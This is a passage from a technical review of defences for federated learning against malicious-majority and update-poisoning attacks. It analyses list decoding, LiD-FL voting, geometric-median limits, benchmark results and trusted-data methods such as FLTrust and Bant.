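The length of the list depends on the honest share of clients, $\alpha$. In the digit example, a candidate is plausible only if at least 25 of the 100 clients support it. If the candidates are so far apart that no client supports two of them, there can be at most four. The limit rises to ten when a tenth of the clients are honest and to 100 when one in a hundred is. The list can't be much shorter in the worst case. *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) explains that if the data consist of $1/\alpha$ well-separated groups of equal size, every group is a valid answer and the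 list must cover them all.

Real updates are spread out, so groups can overlap and the count needs more care. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, sketch a short proof for good data that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. They call a candidate mean consistent if a share $\alpha$ of all the data could have come from a normal distribution centred on it. Take $l$ consistent candidates that are at least $10\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$ apart, which is about 12 when $\alpha$ is one quarter. At that separation, at least half of each candidate's distribution lies closer to its own centre than to any other. These regions don't overlap, and each contains at least $\alpha/2$ of the data, so

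$$l\cdot\frac{\alpha}{2}\le 1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad l\le\frac{2}{\alpha}.$$

For an honest share of one quarter, the limit is eight. (It is really four, because at a separation of 12 nearly all of each distribution, not just half, lies in its own region.)

*List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering* (2020) shortens a long list of candidates by keeping as many as possible subject to a minimum distance between them. Every candidate it drops is close to one it keeps, so if the original list had a good candidate, the short list has one nearly as good.

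Keeping the list of candidates short reduces accuracy, and the loss grows as the honest share falls. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019), the error of even the best candidate must often grow without limit as the share of good data, $\alpha$, approaches zero. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that if the good data are known only to have bounded variance, the best possible error is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt\alpha$. The error then becomes about five times as large when the honest share falls from 25% to 1%.

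A longer list can buy some accuracy back. For normally distributed data, Chen and colleagues prove that the list needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ has a length of

$$\exp\left(\Theta\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides constant factors. Halving the error multiplies the exponent by about four, so a list of ten candidates becomes a list of about 10,000.

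These theorems don't carry over directly to a federated server. The efficient algorithms need a number of data points that grows at least as a power of the number of dimensions, but a server may have only 100 updates with 100,000 parameters each.

### LiD-FL keeps several models and lets clients vote

LiD-FL gets around the shortage of updates by having the server keep a list of $q$ models instead of a list of possible updates. Liu and colleagues published it at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference, in 2025. Each round of LiD-FL has five steps.

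1. The server picks one model from the list at random and sends it to one client, also picked at random.
2. The client trains the model on its own data and returns an update. A Byzantine client returns whatever it likes.
3. The server applies the update and adds the new model to the list, which now has $q+1$ entries.
4. The server sends the whole list to every client. Each honest client tests all the models on data that it has kept out of training and votes for the one with the lowest loss. Attackers vote as they please.
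5. The server discards the model with the fewest votes.

In the basic version, the server doesn't average anything, because no average is safe when most clients are malicious, but a client picked at random still has a known chance of being honest. The clients, never the server, choose from the list of models. When training ends, each client tests the models on its own data and uses the one it finds acceptable.

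The vote protects a good model if the list is long enough. The least popular of $q+1$ models has at most $1/(q+1)$ of the votes, so any model with a larger share survives. If honest clients make up a share $\gamma$ of all clients and vote for the same model, that model survives whenever $\gamma>1/(q+1)$. A list of $q=\lfloor 1/\gamma\rfloor$ models ($1/\gamma$ rounded down) is therefore long enough.

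With 25 honest clients among 100, the server must keep four models, so clients vote on five. To remove the honest clients' choice, the attackers would have to give at least 25 votes to each of the other four, which takes 100 votes, and they have only 75. If the server kept only three models, the attackers could give 25 votes to each of the other three candidates and force a tie. Honest votes may split when two models are about equally good, but the server discards only one model per round, so at least one of the two remains.

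The server must know a lower bound on the honest share to set the length of the list. Liu and colleagues also assume that the clients' data are IID, so that each honest client's private test is a fair test for all of them. If honest clients had different data, they might prefer different models and split their votes, a case Liu and colleagues leave to future work. Their convergence theorem also requires a strongly convex loss (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), so it does not cover neural networks.

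The theorem's client count is also too low. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the chance that the honest clients' choice loses the vote. The exponent should contain the square of the honest clients' margin, but the proof drops the square in the next line, which makes the bound look stronger than it is. With 25% honest clients, four models, and private tests that are accurate 99% of the time, the printed formula gives about 160 clients as enough to guarantee success with 99% probability over 1,500 rounds. Restoring the square raises the number to about 1,050. The error does not affect the voting argument.

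LiD-FL is also slow. A round is guaranteed to make progress only if the server picks the best of its $q$ models (probability $1/q$) and an honest client (probability $\gamma$). With four models and 25% honest clients, that happens in one round out of 16 on average.

Liu and colleagues tested LiD-FL with 35 clients, of whom 40%, 60% or 80% were Byzantine. At 80%, the list had five models, and the server had to send six models to each client every round, or 210 copies in total, to use one update. About 60 of the 1,500 rounds would have been sure to help.

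The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a logistic regression model on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes, when 80% of clients are Byzantine. In the Empire attack, every attacker sends the honest average, reversed and scaled so that the plain average points slightly backwards. The norm-bounded mean limits the length of each update before averaging.

| Rule | Empire | Flipped labels | Flipped signs | LIE | Independent noise |
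|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 57 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 53 |
| Geometric median | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 57 |
| Norm-bounded mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15 | 57 |
| LiD-FL | 55 | 50 | 53 | 53 | 49 |

LiD-FL was the only method that withstood the four coordinated attacks. Its lowest accuracy under any attack was 57% with 40% attackers, 55% with 60% and 49% with 80%. With 60% attackers, a neural network trained with LiD-FL reached 71% to 73% accuracy on FEMNIST and 50% to 53% on CIFAR-10. The other methods stayed below 30% on CIFAR-10 except against independent noise.

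Liu and colleagues averaged each model's test accuracy across the clients and reported the highest average, so these figures are for the best model on the list. That is a fair measure for clients with enough data to find the best model themselves, but a company that wants to ship one model to new users would still have to choose it from the list.

Attackers in these experiments also voted maliciously, usually for the model with the highest loss. When they instead voted at random for any model except the best, most results hardly changed, but the neural network's accuracy under LIE dropped from 72% to 60%. Lists longer than the minimum gave similar accuracy with less variation between runs.

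Using one client's update per round wastes work the others could do. Liu and colleagues therefore tried a version in which the server collects an update from every client and divides them into groups of similar updates, each with as many updates as there are honest clients. The server averages each group and picks one of the averages at random. When 60% of clients were attackers flipping labels, one such grouping method raised the logistic regression model's accuracy from 56% to 61%.

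### Why a scattered majority can lose

All the rules in the table tolerated independent noise from 80% of the clients. The noise in each malicious update was about as large as a real update, so it mostly cancelled out in the average. If the noise were far larger, FedAvg would fail, but truth discovery with inverse-distance weights, which computes the geometric median, could still succeed.

Under the geometric median, every client pulls on the result with equal force. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) calls this principle "one voter, one vote with a unit force". The attackers' combined force therefore depends only on their number and on how closely their directions agree.

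Suppose $h$ honest clients all send the same update, and let $e_j$ be the vector of length one that points from that update towards attacker $j$. Start with the estimate on the honest update and move it a tiny distance $s$ in some direction. The total distance to the honest clients rises by $hs$. The total distance to the attackers falls by at most $s$ times the length of $\sum_j e_j$, and it falls that much only if the move is in the direction of that sum. The honest update is therefore the geometric median exactly when

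$$\Big\lVert\sum_j e_j\Big\rVert\le h.$$

No small step can then reduce the total distance, and because that distance is convex, no large step can either. *Approximating the Distribution of the Median and other Robust Estimators* (2016) proves a version of this condition for each coordinate separately. Gravin and Jia (2026), in *$L_1$ versus $L_2$ Clustering*, use the same balance of unit vectors to compare two kinds of median.

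The author applied this condition to malicious majorities and calculated all the figures below for the geometric median and for logarithmic weights. These are not published results.

If $m$ attackers each pull with unit force in mutually perpendicular directions, their combined pull is $\sqrt m$ by Pythagoras's theorem. Ninety such attackers pull with a force of $\sqrt{90}\approx 9.49$, which is less than 10, so ten honest clients hold the estimate in place. If the 90 attackers all send the same update, their combined pull is 90, far more than ten honest clients can resist. With nine honest clients and 91 perpendicular attackers, the attackers' pull is 9.54, which is enough to move the estimate.

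Independent noise vectors are almost perpendicular to each other. In 100,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.003 and is as likely to be negative as positive.

A small amount of agreement among the attackers is enough to change the result. If $c$ is the average cosine between the directions of two attackers, the sum of all $m$ attackers' directions has squared length $m+m(m-1)c$. Setting this equal to $h^2$ gives the most agreement among attackers that the $h$ honest clients can withstand.

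| Honest clients | Attackers | Pull if scattered | Pull if colluding | Largest safe average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 9.49 | 90 | 0.001 |
| 25 | 75 | 8.66 | 75 | 0.099 |
| 40 | 60 | 7.75 | 60 | 0.435 |
| 49 | 51 | 7.14 | 51 | 0.922 |

Attackers with a bare majority have to coordinate closely to win, but 90 attackers against ten honest clients need almost no coordination. If they split into pairs and both members of each pair send the same random vector, the 45 pairs would pull with a combined force of $2\sqrt{45}\approx 13.4$, which is more than the honest clients' 10. TDFL's clique filter would still pick the ten honest clients, since no other group has more than two members.

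The condition fits Liu and colleagues' results for the geometric median, though they ran only one pass of Weiszfeld's algorithm. Seven honest clients faced 28 attackers, whose pull is about 5.3 if they send independent noise and 28 if they all send the same vector. The geometric median reached 57% accuracy against noise and 1% against the Empire attack. But FedAvg did equally well against noise, so the geometric median may not be the reason for the 57% accuracy.

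Even when the truth-discovery loop converges to the honest clients' update, it may take many passes to get there. Suppose the 90 scattered attackers are at a distance $M$ from the ten honest clients. The loop starts from the plain average, which is about $0.095M$ from the honest update. Near convergence, each pass with inverse-distance weights reduces the remaining distance by only about 5%, because the attackers' pull is almost as strong as the honest clients'. The estimate is about $0.015M$ away after five passes and about $0.0007M$ away after 40. If $M$ is 10,000 times the length of an honest update, the error after 40 passes is still about seven times that length.

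### Honest disagreement weakens the result

Honest clients pull with their full combined force only if they all pull in the same direction. Suppose that each honest update lies at a distance $r$ from the honest average, and that these errors cancel one another and are perpendicular to the attackers' combined pull. If the estimate is a distance $z$ from the honest average, each honest client pulls it back with a force of only $z/\sqrt{z^2+r^2}$, and the rest of its pull goes sideways and cancels. With distant, scattered attackers, the forces balance when

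$$\frac{hz}{\sqrt{z^2+r^2}}=\sqrt m,\qquad\text{so}\qquad z=r\sqrt{\frac{m}{h^2-m}}.$$

With ten honest clients and 90 attackers, $z=3r$, so the estimate is three times as far from the honest average as each honest client is. If the honest updates differ by about their average length, the server gets the right update plus an error three times its size. With 25 honest clients and 75 attackers, the error is only $0.37r$.

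Honest disagreement also limits what a server can guarantee when most clients are honest. Pillutla and colleagues cite a bound on the geometric median's error that is proportional to the spread of the honest updates and grows without limit as the share of attackers approaches one half. *Sharp Concentration Bounds for Bundle-Valued Statistics on Manifolds* (2026) proves a slightly tighter bound that behaves the same way. Cambus and colleagues design a rule whose answer, as long as most clients are honest, is always less than $\sqrt2\,r$ from the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the honest updates, where $r$ is the ball's radius. This bound doesn't grow as the share of attackers approaches one half, but it is still proportional to the spread of the honest updates.

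Those bounds hold however the attackers arrange themselves, but an honest minority has no such guarantee. The figure of $3r$ no longer holds once any of the 90 attackers pair up.

### Logarithmic weights barely separate the same clients

The calculation above applies to inverse-distance weights. CRH's logarithmic weights perform much worse on the same 100 clients, even if the ten honest clients agree perfectly.

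With plain distance and a weighted average, the loop settles about $0.090M$ from the honest update. The clients' distances from that estimate add up to about $90.4M$. An honest client accounts for about a thousandth of this total, which gives it a weight of $\log 1{,}004\approx 6.9$. An attacker accounts for about one part in 91, which gives it a weight of $\log 91\approx 4.5$. An attacker is therefore eleven times as far from the estimate as an honest client, but the honest client has only about one and a half times the weight. The 90 attackers still have 85% of the total weight, compared with 90% in the plain average, and the estimate's distance from the honest update falls only from $0.095M$ to $0.090M$.

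A system with these weights therefore needs a filter to withstand a scattered majority. The scattered attackers are about $1.4M$ from one another, while the honest clients are at distance zero from one another, so a clique filter with almost any threshold would remove all 90 attackers. The weights would then make no difference, because the ten remaining updates are identical.

### What could break the tie

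Any claim that a defence using only the updates works against more than 50% attackers assumes something about how the attackers' updates are spread. For the geometric median, their pulls on the median must largely cancel, and for a clique filter, they must not form the largest group. Either assumption may be reasonable for faulty devices or for attackers who don't know one another, but both are poor for a Sybil attack, because one person can have every fake client send the same vector with no extra effort.

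The attackers lose their advantage if the server has a little information from outside the updates. Charikar and colleagues call one such case the semi-verified model, in which the learner has a large untrusted dataset and a few checked data points. They estimate that about $\log m$ checked points are enough to choose among $m$ candidates. In the digit example, a handful of correctly labelled pictures would show which of the four camps is right. For normally distributed data, Chen and colleagues prove that a number of trusted points proportional to $(\log L)/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to choose from a list of length $L$ with error $\varepsilon$. This number doesn't depend on the data's dimension, so it can be much smaller than the number needed to learn from trusted data alone. The trusted points must still come from the same distribution as the honest clients' data, which is the usual difficulty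 with a validation set.

In LiD-FL, the extra information is the clients' private test data. An honest client knows that its own data are genuine but can't prove this to the server. The server couldn't tell from the votes alone which group is honest, because in the digit example each group would cast 25 votes for its own model.

Knowing more about the clients could also break the tie. If the server knew that a particular client was honest, it could follow that client's camp. If it could limit each person or organisation to one account, the attackers might be unable to fill three camps. A longer record of updates would not help, because the attackers can train on the same false labels in every round.

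## What happens when attackers imitate honest clients or honest clients differ?

A defence that scores clients by distance gives a good score to an attacker who stays close to the honest clients and a bad score to an honest client with unusual data. Attacks that exploit this are much more effective when clients' data are non-IID. In a large 2025 benchmark, only one defence worked well with non-IID data on both datasets, and it had its own trusted data.

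### One distance, two explanations

Suppose that one of six clients is an attacker, and that the server has measured how far each update lies from the estimated truth.

| Client | Distance |
|---|---|
| A (honest) | 0.7 |
| B (honest) | 0.9 |
| C (honest) | 1.0 |
| D (malicious) | 1.1 |
| E (honest) | 1.2 |
| F (honest, unusual data) | 2.6 |

A cut-off of 3 keeps every client, including the attacker, D. A cut-off of 2 removes F but still keeps D. To remove D, the server has to set the cut-off below 1.1, which also removes E and F. No cut-off removes D and keeps F, because D is closer.

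Reliability weights have the same problem in a milder form. FedTruth keeps every client to avoid losing rare data, but its inverse-distance formula would give D 2.4 times as much weight as F. A logarithmic formula would give D 1.8 times as much.

*ProDiGy* (2025), a defence designed for non-IID data, scores clients on dissimilarity as well as closeness.

*Fairis* (2026) considers attackers who try to make the model treat groups of people unequally while keeping its overall accuracy almost unchanged. Distance measures can miss these attackers because their updates look normal in size and in their effect on predictions, so *Fairis* weights clients by a fairness score instead of distance.

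Honest updates can also be large by design. In $q$-fair federated learning, each client multiplies its update by its loss raised to the power $q$, which gives more influence to clients that the model serves badly. With $q=1$, a client with a loss of 4 and an update of length 0.5 sends a vector of length 2. An attacker with a loss of 1 can send the same vector by using an update four times as long as the honest client's. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a server that receives only the product cannot tell these cases apart by size.

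FUSE separates attackers from unusual honest clients using a validation set of 20 trusted labelled examples per class. The server calculates the update that each class would produce, then checks whether some mixture of classes could have produced a client's update. An honest client with mostly rare classes can pass this test even if its update is far from everyone else's. FUSE rejected at most 9.7% of the updates from honest clients with high losses, but it needs the validation set.

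### Who pays for the filtering?

Removing F mainly harms the people whose data F holds, because the model learns less about them. They may be the patients or users the model already served worst. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge in their impact statement that robust rules may discard "minority perspectives" and describe a trade-off between inclusivity and robustness.

Average accuracy can hide this harm. If a hospital has 2% of all patients and the model's accuracy on them drops from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy drops by only 0.8 points. Sun and colleagues therefore also report accuracy for the tenth of clients for whom it is lowest. Under the most damaging attack on CIFAR-10, FLTrust's accuracy was 43.8% overall and 30.5% for those clients.

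*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) examines which hospitals are disadvantaged by Byzantine robustness when a few of them train a model together. It separates the damage done by an attack from the loss of the attacker's honest data, since a large hospital that turns malicious also stops contributing useful records. It also notes that when a robust rule weights clients by dataset size, its breakdown point depends on the share of data that malicious clients hold, not on how many clients are malicious. A single hospital with more than half of the records could therefore control the result.

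### Attacks that stay within the honest spread

Some attackers estimate how much honest updates vary and shift their own slightly within that range. Others search for the most harmful update that still passes a distance test. Adaptive attackers design their updates around the specific rule the server uses. Hiding limits the harm each malicious update can do, so attackers must trade damage against the risk of detection.

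Imitation can work well against truth discovery, as the earlier example of seven honest clients with independent errors and three attackers who all send the same update shows. If every error has length 1, an attacker's update is exactly as far from each honest update as the honest updates are from one another.

Even so, the attackers are closer to the plain average (0.75, compared with 0.98 for an honest client) because they agree with one another. Inverse-distance weights therefore raise their combined share of the weight from 30% to 36% in the first pass and to 41% by the end. Truth discovery does worse here than no defence, even though 70% of the clients are honest. Its final estimate is 0.47 from the right update, compared with 0.40 for the plain average.

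### Small biases and long memories

A shift that does little harm in one round can matter after many, because a constant bias accumulates while chance errors partly cancel. In the example, the attackers shift the estimate by 0.41 in the same direction every round, while the honest clients' errors shift it by about 0.22 in a random direction. Suppose training undoes a tenth of the accumulated drift each round. The bias then builds up to 4.1, where the amount undone each round equals the 0.41 added, while the chance errors build up to only about 0.5.

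A server that stores updates from earlier rounds has a better chance of detecting an attacker who adds a consistent bias. If it averages each client's last ten updates, independent errors shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ while the bias stays the same size. An attacker whose updates were no more extreme than those of honest clients in any single round then stands out clearly.

Averaging doesn't help an honest client with unusual data, though. A hospital with unusual patients differs from the others in much the same way every round, so a longer record makes it look more suspicious.

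Scoring clients on their history also lets attackers earn trust before they attack. Suppose a client's score is the share of rounds in which it behaved well. After 50 good rounds, ten attacks in a row lower its score only to 0.83. Giving recent rounds more weight makes the score fall faster after attacks, but also recover faster. If each round's score is 90% of the old score plus 10% of the new behaviour, a client with a perfect record falls below 0.5 after seven attacks, and seven good rounds then bring it back to 0.75.

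Tahmasebian and colleagues' results for RobustFed$_t$, the truth-discovery system that uses history, don't show how it would treat a client that builds up a good record and then attacks.

### The 2025 benchmark

*SoK*, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, is the broadest test of how defences perform against imitation and on non-IID data. It combines 15 attacks, 17 defences, two datasets (MNIST and CIFAR-10), two training algorithms and two ways of dividing the data, for a total of 2,040 settings. Eight of the attacks tamper with updates to ruin the model, and the other seven try to make it commit particular mistakes, mostly through backdoors. All clients take part in every round.

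The next table gives accuracy on MNIST in per cent, averaged over the defences, when clients take one training step per round. Min-Sum is a variant of Min-Max that limits the sum of an update's distances from the honest updates instead of the largest distance. In the Mimic attack, the malicious clients copy one honest client.

| Attack | IID | Non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 93.7 |
| Mimic | 95.9 | 91.2 |
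| Random noise | 58.0 | 66.2 |
| Flipped signs | 51.5 | 42.3 |
| LIE | 88.7 | 31.6 |
| Min-Max | 87.2 | 27.6 |
| Min-Sum | 87.9 | 26.0 |

LIE, Min-Max and Min-Sum keep malicious updates within the spread of honest ones. They did little harm with IID data, where that spread is narrow, but were the most damaging attacks with non-IID data. Random noise does not rely on blending in, and it was slightly less effective with non-IID data. Mimic copies honest clients' updates, so its updates are indistinguishable from honest ones, but it did almost no harm on MNIST.

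However, the crude attacks, random noise and flipped signs, were among the three most effective at reducing the model's accuracy across all settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adding too many constraints to evade detection can weaken an attack.

The defences differed widely in accuracy when averaged over the eight attacks on the model's accuracy, again with one training step per round. DnC finds the direction in which updates vary most and removes the updates furthest along it.

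| Defence | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.2 | 47.0 | 57.4 | 51.1 |
| Krum | 70.4 | 45.5 | 65.8 | 43.9 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 91.9 | 52.3 | 71.4 | 61.0 |
| Geometric median | 66.2 | 45.3 | 66.7 | 63.4 |
| DnC | 95.1 | 66.1 | 75.2 | 52.3 |
| FLAME | 94.4 | 55.0 | 74.6 | 51.7 |
| FoolsGold | 85.1 | 81.1 | – | – |
| FLTrust | 95.4 | 88.3 | 75.4 | 69.3 |

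Several defences worked well with IID data, but only FLTrust worked well on both datasets with non-IID data, and it had trusted data from the same distribution as the clients' data. FoolsGold, which penalises similarity, came close on MNIST. But it fell to 41.5% when clients trained for longer between rounds, and it failed to run on CIFAR-10 because its settings did not carry over. Zhang and colleagues conclude that there are almost no robust defences for non-IID data.

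None of the 17 defences is a truth-discovery system. The closest is the geometric median, which FedTruth computes when it uses inverse-distance weights and Euclidean distance. The geometric median did slightly worse than the plain average on MNIST, but on non-IID CIFAR-10 it was one of the best defences that don't use trusted data. It was weak against the seven targeted attacks, which succeeded 62.5% of the time on MNIST and 51.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 22.2% and 17.9% against FLAME. This agrees with FedTruth's own tests, in which Euclidean distance missed most of the backdoors.

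Averaging results over attacks makes a defence with one serious weakness look better than it is, because a real attacker would choose the attack that works. In the FUSE experiments by Sun and colleagues, FLTrust reached 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against random noise but only 44% against Min-Sum.

The benchmark also never tests a malicious majority. In a separate experiment on MNIST, the attackers' share rose from 10% to 48%. FLTrust and DnC lost about one point of accuracy against the strongest attacks on the model, FLAME lost about 20 and Krum about 35.

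### Attackers who change their behaviour

*EnCAgg*, by a different group of Zhang and colleagues, is designed for attackers who decide in each round whether to attack, so the number of malicious updates keeps changing. The server relies on at least two clients it knows to be honest and keeps no trust scores that an attacker could build up.

1. The server reduces each update to two numbers, its positions along the two directions in which the updates differ most.
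2. It groups nearby updates with a density-based clustering method. The distance between two of the known honest clients decides what counts as near.
3. It keeps the group that contains those two clients, or failing that the group nearest to them. For now it also keeps isolated updates, which may come from honest clients with unusual data.
4. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest group. The server clusters again, and the artificial points can act as a bridge to honest updates just outside the group.
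5. The server drops everything still outside the group, along with the artificial points, and averages the original updates of the clients that remain.

The table shows accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10. It adds EnCAgg and four other rules to the results given earlier for DPFLA, again with at most 10% or 60% of clients attacking in any round. The FLGuardian defence clusters the updates separately for each layer of the network.

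| Rule | UA-FedRec, 10% | UA-FedRec, 60% | LIE, 10% | LIE, 60% | Min-Max, 10% | Min-Max, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 73.78 | 11.20 | 73.25 | 17.16 | 71.36 | 17.09 |
| Median | 46.70 | 9.80 | 31.89 | 16.46 | 32.63 | 17.15 |
| FLGuardian | 80.02 | 9.12 | 80.38 | 16.56 | 80.12 | 16.58 |
| FLTrust | 80.09 | 79.44 | 56.48 | 20.19 | 53.44 | 18.95 |
| EnCAgg | 81.86 | 81.54 | 81.01 | 80.69 | 80.58 | 80.39 |

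EnCAgg lost less than half a point when the limit rose from 10% to 60%. FLTrust withstood UA-FedRec at 60% but collapsed under the two attacks that imitate honest updates, so its trusted data did not guarantee protection. On MIND, a news-recommendation dataset, EnCAgg's AUC fell only from 65.25 to 62.34 as the share of malicious clients rose from 5% to 80%.

The researchers also designed an attack against EnCAgg in which the attacker knows the rule and the honest updates. The malicious updates look normal in the two directions that the server examines and do their harm in the others. With 60% malicious clients, EnCAgg still reached 94.67%, compared with 76.08% for FLTrust, the next best.

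We can learn little about truth discovery from these results, because the paper discusses TDFL and MODEL as related work but tests neither. It also omits an obvious comparison with averaging only the clients known to be honest. With 20 clients and 60% of them malicious, the paper's assumptions would let the server know up to four of the eight honest ones, and training on those four might do nearly as well.

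Step 4 is meant to save honest clients with unusual data, but removing it on MIND lowered performance by only about 0.1 points. Either few clients needed saving, or they have little effect on an average over all users.

### Repairing old rules with synthetic updates

Fang and colleagues argue that researchers don't need to invent new aggregation rules. Their system, FoundationFL, still uses the median or trimmed mean but first makes the updates more alike.

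The server forms two extreme vectors from the largest and smallest values that clients sent for each parameter. It measures the distance from each client's update to the nearer extreme and selects the client with the greatest distance. It then adds copies of that client's update, by default one for every two clients, and takes the median or trimmed mean of all the updates. With 100 clients, it would combine 150 updates, 50 of them copies.

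Fang and colleagues tested 12 attacks on six datasets, usually with 20% malicious clients. An attack designed against the median and trimmed mean raised the median's error rate on CIFAR-10 from 25% to 84%, but with synthetic updates the error rate was 24%. In a more extreme test on MNIST, where each client had only four of the ten digits, the same attack gave error rates of 58% for the median and 11% with synthetic updates.

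FoundationFL still needs an honest majority. On MNIST, its error rate stayed at or below 12% with 45% malicious clients. At 50%, an attack designed against Krum raised the error rate to 27% when FoundationFL used the median and 64% when it used the trimmed mean.

The method also depends on which client the server copies. If it copied an attacker 50 times, 26 malicious clients among 100 would be enough for a majority of the 150 updates. With 20 malicious clients, the honest ones would still have 80 of the 150 updates, so the median would still work. The server can select an attacker because attackers help to set the extremes from which it measures. When Fang and colleagues updated the model with the selected update alone, two of the seven attacks raised the error rate to 91%, which suggests that the server had often selected an attacker.

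The convergence proof avoids this problem by assuming that the server creates the synthetic updates from clean data, which the actual method does not use. Fang and colleagues also assume that attackers cannot see the synthetic updates, but their attackers know the rule and every client's update, so they can work out which update the server will copy.

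## What other defences work against a malicious majority, and what do they need?

Several defences have kept a model accurate with 70% to 90% malicious clients, but each needs something that truth discovery does not. FLTrust and Bant need trusted data on the server, and MeritFed needs one client with sound data. FedREDefense works only against attackers who fabricate updates instead of training. MUDGUARD returns several models instead of one, and FoolsGold works only if attackers resemble one another more than honest clients do. Most of these defences must also inspect each client's update, which conflicts with secure aggregation, a common privacy technique that hides individual updates from the server.

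### Trusted data on the server

In FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, introduced, the server collects a small clean dataset, by default 100 examples, and trains on it every round as a client would. This gives the server an update of its own, $\delta_0$. Each client's trust score depends on the angle between its update and the server's:

$$TS_k=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle\delta_k,\delta_0\rangle}{\lVert\delta_k\rVert\,\lVert\delta_0\rVert}\right).$$

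An update in the same direction as the server's scores 1, an update at 60 degrees to it scores 0.5, and anything at 90 degrees or more scores 0. The server then rescales every update to the length of its own and takes the weighted average:

$$\hat\delta=\frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\sum_k TS_k\,\frac{\lVert\delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\delta_k\rVert}\,\delta_k.$$

Rescaling makes boosting useless, and the floor at zero removes reversed updates. On MNIST, removing the floor raised the error rate from 5% to 28% even without an attack. Removing the rescaling let a boosted backdoor raise the error rate to 94%.

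A malicious majority cannot reverse the model's direction under this rule, because the rule counts only updates that point at least slightly the same way as the server's. It can still push the model sideways. Suppose ten honest clients each score 0.5, while 90 attackers all send the same update, which is nearly perpendicular to the server's and scores 0.12. The attackers then have 68% of the weight. The model moves 0.24 times the length of the server's update in the server's direction, down from 0.5 without the attackers, and 0.68 times that length in the attackers' direction.

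Cao and colleagues' convergence theorem for FLTrust covers any number of malicious clients, but it cannot be right as printed. As the learning rate approaches zero, the model should barely change, yet the formula still gives a fixed rate of progress. The evidence for FLTrust is therefore experimental. With 100 clients and uneven MNIST data, its error rate stayed close to that of FedAvg without attackers until more than 90% of the clients were malicious. Against an attack designed for FLTrust, it tolerated from about 40% to more than 60% malicious clients across six datasets. Training on the 100 trusted examples alone gave an error rate of 21%, so the clients' contributions were still useful.

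The trusted data must resemble the clients' data. Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing an increasing share of the 100 trusted examples from a single class. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 in per cent, and its second row shows the results with 20% malicious clients.

| Share of trusted data from one class | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 18 | 18 | 18 | 21 | 90 |
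| Attack designed for FLTrust | 20 | 20 | 27 | 68 | 90 |

Moderate bias did little harm, but at 80% the model was useless even when every client was honest.

FLTrust did worse in later tests. *FedREDefense* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) tested it with very uneven data across clients, 28% of which were malicious. Two backdoor attacks on Fashion-MNIST succeeded about 98% of the time against FLTrust, the same as against FedAvg. FLTrust also failed against the LIE and Min-Max attacks in the EnCAgg experiments.

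FLTrust adds no work for clients, but the server has to train on its 100 examples each round, and someone has to collect and label them. Cao and colleagues give the example of Google, which had employees type on Gboard to produce such data.

### Testing each update

A server with trusted data can also try out each update and see whether the model improves. This is the approach of Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, in *Bant*, which they presented at AAAI in 2026. Let $L_0$ be the model's loss on the server's validation set. The server calculates how much each client's update would reduce it,

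$$\theta_k=L_0(w)-L_0(w+\delta_k),$$

and replaces negative values with zero. The client's new weight mixes its old weight with its share of the total improvement:

$$r_k^{\text{new}}=(1-\beta)\,r_k^{\text{old}}+\beta\,\frac{\max(\theta_k,0)}{\sum_j\max(\theta_j,0)}.$$

Each new weight includes part of the old one because an honest update can raise the loss by chance. Suppose five clients start with weights of 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.5. Two updates lower the loss, by 0.03 and 0.01, and the other three raise it. The two helpful clients get weights of 0.475 and 0.225. The others keep 0.1 each for future rounds, but the server leaves their updates out of this round.

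Molodtsov and colleagues' method needs only one honest client, and the server can fill that role because their theory counts it as a client. However, training is slower when few clients are honest. One term in their bound is proportional to the number of clients divided by the number of honest ones, so it is ten times as large when only a tenth are honest as when all are. The bound also includes errors that more training cannot remove, which come from differences among honest clients' data and from the small validation set.

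The AutoBant variant uses the validation set to search for the weights that make the combined update reduce the loss most. The SimBant variant uses it to compare the model's outputs after a client's update with its outputs after the server's own update.

The most realistic test used electrocardiograms from five hospitals, each with 10,000 to 20,000 records. The server had 100 records from a public dataset collected elsewhere. The table gives F1 scores for detecting atrial fibrillation. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1.

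| Rule | No attack | Flipped labels, 60% | Random updates, 60% | Empire, 80% | LIE, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| FLTrust | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Bant | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| AutoBant | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| SimBant | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Bant and SimBant withstood all four attacks, including one in which four of the five hospitals were malicious. The result also shows that outside data can sometimes replace a validation set drawn from the clients' own patients.

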